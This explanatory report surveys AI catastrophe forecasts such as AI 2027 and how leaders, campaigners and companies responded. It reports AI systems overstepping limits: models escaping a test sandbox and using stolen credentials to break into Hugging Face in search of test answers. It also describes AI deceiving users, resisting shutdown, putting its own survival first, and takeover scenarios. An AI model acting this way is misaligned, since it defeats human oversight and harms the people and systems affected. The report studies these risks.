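# How Political and Religious Leaders Have Responded to Forecasts of AI Catastrophe

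## What do the AI catastrophe forecasts say?

In September 2026, US President Donald Trump called fears of artificial intelligence (AI) going rogue a "hoax", and Pope Leo XIV told reporters that such fears are not "fake news", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*. Both men were reacting to warnings that advanced AI could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. AI researchers, company employees and independent forecasters have publicized such warnings widely since 2023.

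Some of the warnings are forecasts in the strict sense, with a date or a probability so that people can check them later. Some are AI catastrophe scenarios, which are dated or step-by-step accounts of how AI development could end in mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Writers also use the term "existential risk" for the risk of extinction or any other permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

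### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do. The idea that AGI would lead to superintelligence dates back to at least 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote a paper that jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself mental work, so a machine that surpassed people at all mental work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion"; many researchers now call it recursive self-improvement. He also added a condition that is quoted less often, that the first such machine would have to be "docile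 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. If alignment fails in a system powerful enough to resist, the result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down AI that acts against their wishes. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, discussed the state of this work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

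*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest argument that misaligned AI would lead to human extinction. It argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that current methods will very probably give it the wrong ones, and that a system with the wrong goals would be lethal if it outclassed humanity in economic, scientific and military ability. For the first claim, it cites the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous score, though, so it is weaker evidence about politics or biology. The claim about wrong goals has no comparable track record behind it, and the conclusion depends on all four claims being true.

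### The warnings before 2025

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement gives no date, probability, mechanism or policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it, but nobody can check it against events as a forecast. Hinton has given probabilities elsewhere, but the figures vary. In one remark he gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in another, from April 2024, he put the existential risk at more than 50%.

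Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made far more checkable claims in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". The *AI Prophecy Index* (2025), an online ledger of public AI forecasts, tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's predictions and describes them as focused on near-term AGI, computing power and national security.

### *AI 2027*, step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combined the same three concerns in a story dated month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after publicly breaking with the company in mid-2024, according to co-author Scott Alexander's post *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, written more than a year before ChatGPT's release, predicted models that reason in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training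 runs costing $100 million. The group says the post also got many things wrong.

For the new scenario, the team drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play as governments or companies. They presented it as an attempt at accuracy and made no recommendations. They invented a leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and placed its rivals three to nine months behind.

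The story opens in 2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. OpenBrain focuses on models that can speed up AI research. Training its first such model, Agent-1, takes roughly 200 times as much computation as training GPT-4 did.

Automated coding arrives in March 2027, in the form of what the team calls a superhuman coder: a system that matches the best engineer at a leading AI company on every coding task and works faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. They can carry out experiments but still depend on people for the best ideas. Automated research follows within months, because each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* sets out the supporting calculation:

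| Milestone | Date | Speed of AI research, relative to people without such AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

The story depends mostly on these multipliers. At five times the normal pace, the four months from March to July produce 20 months of ordinary progress. At 25 times, the next four months produce more than eight years of it. Anyone who accepts the first two rows will find it hard to reject the last, but anyone who thinks the true figure for the first row is 1.5 would expect the decade to go differently.

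Meanwhile, in this scenario, the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Each government takes control of its country's AI effort, the companies tighten security, and the best models disappear from public view. Most countries, and parts of the US government, no longer know how advanced the technology is. After a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, other states realize the race is on but find that they cannot stop it.

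The story then splits into two endings, depending on how an Oversight Committee of AI company leaders and political figures weighs the danger of losing the race against the danger that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the committee continues development to keep the American lead. After a period of frantic automation, the AI kills all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee slows research and puts more resources into alignment, and people survive. Superintelligent systems advise the president and negotiate a new world order on their countries' behalf. New medicines arrive every week, and most people live on a basic income while power becomes concentrated among those who own or control the AI systems.

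The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from much the same premises. But they later summed up the two endings as a prediction of either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power". The choice between endings has an obvious appeal for readers in government, who include Vice-President JD Vance, because the outcome depends on what a handful of officials decide in one room.

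### *AI 2040* and the alarm of September 2026

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The states involved deliberately accept a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The group does not expect events to go this way. It wrote the plan as a scenario because it thinks most AI policy proposals stop seeming plausible once someone tries to narrate how they would succeed.

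Shorter and blunter warnings followed in September. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts three of them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction from AI within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) adds a warning from Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These warnings did not persuade Franzen, who was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. That worry is compatible with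 the others, since the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* already includes a version of it.

### How far can the forecasts be trusted?

The title of *AI 2027* is misleading about when Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could not arrive much before 2027 but could easily take until the 2040s. A forecaster can therefore consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it.

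The forecast dates have also moved considerably, in both directions. Around the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gives the revised outlook as autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Malcolm Murray, a risk expert who worked on the International AI Safety Report, said many others were also pushing their dates back as they noticed how uneven AI performance was.

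*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, reversing the earlier drift toward later dates. The main evidence was that AI models' time horizon had been doubling about every four months. The time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR, is the length of software task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured in the hours a skilled human would need.

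The largest jump came on 10 November 2026, after METR had studied the pace of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and see a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. They called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and, ideally, an industry-wide pause.

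Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the probability of such a speedup by November below 4%. They concede that the model was wrong and could not firmly establish why. Because the forecast moved from the early 2030s to 2027 within a year, it is better read as a range of several years than as a single date.

The predictions that have already come due have been fairly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's February assessment of its own work, found that measured quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if every prediction counts equally, and that most of the qualitative claims were on track. The best score on a standard coding benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly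 above the predicted $18 billion. The group also acknowledged an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. Time horizons grew at the pace its model had actually implied, which was a third slower than the faulty graph showed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasters in October and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate, with actual progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. That range is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, so it offers little independent confirmation. Todd's revenue comparison is more independent. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

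The most detailed criticism of the method is a 2025 review in Inference Magazine. The reviewer also expected rapid progress but thought the dates aggressive. The scenario's forecast assumes that growth in the time horizon will itself accelerate, because a model that has mastered one-hour tasks can chain several of them together. On that assumption, agents go from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026 alone. The reviewer had heard that training did not carry over to longer tasks nearly so well, and noted that steady exponential growth gives very different dates.

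Another objection is that AI research needs more hardware than the scenario provides. A technique that helps a small model can hurt a large one, so researchers have to test an idea at many sizes, for days or weeks at a time. In the scenario, 200,000 automated coders share the equivalent of five million H100 chips, a standard Nvidia processor for AI. That leaves 25 chips each, so most of the coders would be waiting to run experiments. The reviewer expected a superhuman coder to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, well short of the fivefold gain in the scenario, and discounted the later multipliers in the same way. A third objection, that the revenue figures were fanciful, now looks wrong.

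In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, because it is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation and people disagree strongly about whether growth in the measure should accelerate. They added two other measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. On hardware, the METR study comes closest to a test. A 1.7-fold speedup falls inside the reviewer's range, but the reviewer meant that range for a full superhuman coder, and the speedup appeared before any company had reported having one. This favours the forecasters if AI really caused the acceleration.

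Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later questioned how much of the acceleration came from AI labour. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that extra hardware probably explains about as much of it, because a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more chips to experiment with. Some of the outside calculations also relied on informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if even a sevenfold gain were real, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and their answers imply a gain of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that METR measured the automation of AI research, and that a machine that excels at AI research may still lack the data it needs to excel at everything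 else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below even and worries that some people are overreacting.

Larger panels give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when, if ever, AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a median year of 2047. The experts' median was 2050.

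Such panels have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress on questions whose answers can be checked. The median forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, but Todd notes that AI had already reached three hours in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026. These results are a reason to think that 2047 is more likely to be too late than too early for so broad a milestone, though they don't refute that date.

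Specialists' views shifted again after the METR study. On 19 November Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in a potential runaway loop. In the same week Patel published Christiano's estimates of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and a risk of AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. The twenty-year gap between these forecasts and the panel's comes partly from the wording of the question and partly from the panel having answered before November. The rest comes from the disagreement Tadepalli identifies over whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI mastering everything else.

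The predictions in *AI 2027* that have proved accurate concern benchmarks, revenue and computing power. No data from 2025 or 2026 bears directly on its claim that a superintelligence would turn on humanity, which still rests on the argument about goals. A political leader can therefore consistently accept how fast the forecast expects AI to advance and doubt that the result will be catastrophe.

### Four levels of engagement

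Leaders can engage with these forecasts at four levels. The lowest is knowing of a forecast, from reading it or from a briefing. The second is taking a public position for or against it, so Trump's "hoax" and Leo's reply both belong here. The third is a commitment without legal force by a government or another institution, such as signing a declaration or agreeing on voluntary tests with companies. The highest is a law, order or enforcement act that binds companies or agencies.

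Governments do not always move through these levels in order, and a state may regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. A binding measure therefore counts as a response to a forecast only if evidence links the two, such as the text of the law or the stated reasons of the people who passed it.

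## How do the forecasts reach people in power?

Ministers and legislators come across the forecasts through the press, podcasts, tabletop exercises, meetings with campaigners, and public statements by people who work at AI companies. Few of them read technical papers on AI. Podcasts reach far more people than meetings do, but meetings are more likely to produce a commitment, because campaigners talk to one or two people at a time in a parliamentary office and ask them for a signature.

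### Press and podcasts

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the weeks after its release in April 2025, and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also went on Hard Fork, a *New York Times* technology podcast, and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed two team members, and others gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. Beck and the *Times* share few listeners, so the scenario had an audience on both sides of American politics from the start.

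Vice-President Vance, who read the scenario, is the best-documented case of an official paying attention, but these numbers don't measure how many officials did. The team doubted that the publicity would lead to much public pressure. They predicted that in 2027 only 4% of respondents would name AI in Gallup's poll on the most important problem. They reasoned that the poll's results barely move even for problems many people worry about (climate change had scored 1% the month before) and that the most frightening capabilities would stay secret. The point about secrecy has held up poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws nearly two decades old, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

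### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials take a forecast as given and decide how to respond. The AI Futures Project runs one based on the premises of *AI 2027* and has invited people who work in AI policy. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one session. About a dozen people played roles that included the US president, the president's chief of staff and a character who stood for the entire AI safety field. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Adler rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values and got a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

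The players determine how the story ends, but they can't change how fast AI improves, because the game follows the timetable in *AI 2027*. Critics dispute that timetable more than any other part of the scenario, and playing the game provides no evidence that the timetable is right.

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that advises on public policy, runs a larger series of exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the series' loss-of-control scenario, Robot Insurgency, over two months starting in spring 2025. Each session takes two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor.

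In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players question an expert, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response. The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

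The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both, so players in every session asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly. Many also thought the United States had no workable plan for the second turn.

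Most of the 50 participants in the four runs were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those took part in a single session. Some of the funding came from donors who also finance AI safety work, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

Officials are more likely to have rehearsed for the misuse of AI, or for a conflict between states, than for a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists rehearsed a response to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a scenario called Two Moonshots covers six sessions that open with news of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year. *Insights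 from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were exploiting a model whose developer the government had funded. In July 2026, members of the US Congress played a war game about suspected Chinese attacks on ports, railways and airports, only a few of which involved AI (House Homeland Security Committee, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise*, 2026).

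It is hard to say whether any of this changes minds. RAND's notetakers recorded which issues the players argued over and which capabilities and plans they wanted. Those records suit RAND's purpose of preparing governments for a crisis, but they do not show whether anyone left more worried than they came. Adler reports a change of mind, but already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

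Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game from researchers at Cambridge and other universities, is explicitly meant to persuade. The page *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists among the game's purposes making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams. Four to twelve players act as elected officials, company heads and their advisers for about four hours. Each round covers two years, so a game often runs into the 2030s. The organizers survey players before and after, which is the right way to detect a change of opinion, but CSER says the resulting papers are still to come. When the organizers drew lessons from 43 games, they relied on the experience of the people running them, so for now the evidence that exercises persuade officials is anecdotal.

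### Direct briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, makes its case directly to legislators. It began in Britain with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. Nearly all the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

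Many of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist shutdown without any engineer having programmed them to. One interrupted halfway through to ask what a single parliamentarian could do about the problem, and García Martínez now brings up practical steps much earlier. The first is to sign a short statement. Staffers and MPs who saw a draft all predicted that nobody would sign a statement that used the word "extinction".

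By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so were the hardest to win, because early supporters took the greatest risk. Growth was steady up to 40 or 50 signatories, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work.

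The statement's wording helps explain its success. It opens by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation its government had already promised. A parliamentarian can agree with all of that without believing that extinction is likely. Signing still means taking a public position, but a milder one than the word "extinction" suggests.

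ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March. According to the AI Governance Tracker, which follows policy documents, more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators have backed a stronger statement asking Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence.

| Country | People briefed | Staff on the work | Public supporters |
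|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | more than 160 meetings in 16 months | about 3 | 125 |
| Canada | 100 lawmakers in about 9 months | 1 | more than 30 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about 9 months | about 1.2 | no count reported |

About 48.5% of the British politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate for a cold approach on an unfamiliar subject, but politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the signatories what they had believed beforehand. If at most half of the 160 meetings produced a signature, around 45 of the 125 signatures must have come another way, such as by email or before the conversation started. Messages from the public had much less effect. ControlAI's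 British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten supporters.

lgonza and a co-author judge the campaign to be among the fastest of nine that they compared. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Their figures are also less flattering than their verdict. The signatories make up about 9% of the country's parliamentarians, and most of the ones ControlAI briefed are backbenchers, who do not run departments. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 such meetings, more than the 28 that all voices from outside the industry had between them. Two debates in the House of Lords followed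 ControlAI's briefings, as did a proposed amendment to a government bill, but ministers heard mostly from the industry.

Legislators also organize such conversations themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a roundtable that a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Members discussed AI's use in the war with Iran, its demand for energy, and more distant dangers.

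### Warnings from inside the companies

Company insiders can get a hearing without a campaigner's help. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

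A week later, on 28 July, employees of competing companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

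The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. A company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals, so it needs an outside body that can hold all of them to the same rules and check that they comply. That reasoning explains why competitors signed the same statement and addressed it to Washington instead of their own boards.

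The September warnings were less diplomatic. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It spread further after Hubinger backed it and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Both statements appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Elon Musk had already given estimates as high as 20%, and in 2025 Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but most people who read Hubinger's post had never seen such a number from someone building the technology.

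In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to putting a number on the risk. He argues that journalists and other outsiders who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that the figure is a personal judgement. Events will not settle it, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with a 10% risk. But the lack of a track record also counts against confidence that the risk is close to zero, so his objection supports wide uncertainty rather than reassurance.

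Others suspected that the warning was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Talk of a dangerously powerful product might well attract investors, but it is harder to explain as marketing an admission that the company has no plan for controlling that product. Coxon denied that the warning was a stunt and claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, a claim that nobody outside the companies can check.

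Politicians responded to Coxon's post within days. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the insiders' admissions as the reason for a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar called them a wake-up call, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Sanders also arranged a briefing for senators the following week. The two were already working together on the bill the week before the post, so it gave them an argument for an existing plan.

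Company leaders then moved from warnings to proposals. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The law would also let the government block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps two or three months, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

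On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different mechanism, described in The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass people and would raise it only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They favoured measuring the gap with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that the score is easy to manipulate and leaves out much of what makes a model capable. The disagreement matters to legislators because a limit that companies can game would not restrain them. Opponents accuse the companies of seeking rules that suit themselves.

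### What the warnings do to an audience

The oldest complaint about extinction warnings is that they distract from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the social effects of language models, made it in March 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that the harm comes from companies choosing to exploit workers, take other people's data, fill the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrate power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of powerful future minds hides the people responsible. An editorial in *Nature* that June added that such talk lets a small circle of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

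Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

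This is good evidence that people who worry more about extinction don't necessarily worry less about bias or fraud. But the objection is largely about institutions. Ministers have limited hours and legislatures have limited days for debate, so time they spend on extinction is time they can't spend on bias or fraud. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public just after they had read some headlines, so we can't infer from their result how a committee divides its time over a year.

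Longer arguments do not necessarily persuade people who already hold a considered view. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them examine each other's reasons over several weeks. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them experienced forecasters, put it at 0.12%. ControlAI's results suggest that a backbencher who has never thought about the question may be much easier to persuade.

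There is little direct evidence on officials. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The policymakers expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. The survey predates *AI 2027* and most of the briefings, and local officials have little power over frontier models.

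In García Martínez's meetings in Parliament, a present harm made politicians more willing to hear about a future one, which is evidence against the distraction objection. Sexualized deepfakes led some members to ask whether existing law was adequate, and they then wanted to learn more about AI, including the dangers that ControlAI had come to discuss. This account may be skewed, because a campaigner whose job is to persuade politicians is likely to remember the meetings that went well.

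## How did governments first respond to extinction warnings?

Governments first took up the extinction warnings in the spring of 2023, but by February 2025 most had turned to economic growth and national security. During this period, leaders heard the warnings mostly from scientists and the heads of AI companies, because ControlAI had not yet begun its briefings in Parliament. Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden, who shaped the early response more than anyone, have both left office.

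| Measure | Did it bind anyone? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | The companies never formally withdrew them |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Yes, makers of the largest models had to report to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | It still stands, without any means of enforcement |
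| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No | It survives under another name |
| US Senate forums, autumn 2023 | No | They led to a policy roadmap but no law on frontier models |
| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | It would have | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |

### The first meetings

On 4 May 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden joined briefly. Later that month, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, which all three executives had signed. Sunak had therefore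 discussed the danger with them before most of the public heard of it.

The first concrete result came on 21 July, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about dangers and develop ways to label AI-generated content. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. Congress has passed no such regulation, so the promises have not expired, but compliance is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking them.

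Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in September. She urged members to adopt the EU's AI Act quickly and asked for a global scientific body, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to assess AI's risks and benefits. The Act binds companies and has been in force since August 2024, but only the scientific body was a new proposal. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she took office in 2019, and the Commission published its draft in 2021, so the statement gave her a new argument for a law already under way.

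### Sunak's speech

Sunak (2023) quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. That day his government published its own analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. Sunak called the publication highly unusual. He first discussed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely.

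Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over the risk of extinction, and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very grave and because many of the warnings came from the technology's biggest developers. His argument required only a small chance of a very bad outcome, so a listener could accept it without believing any particular forecast.

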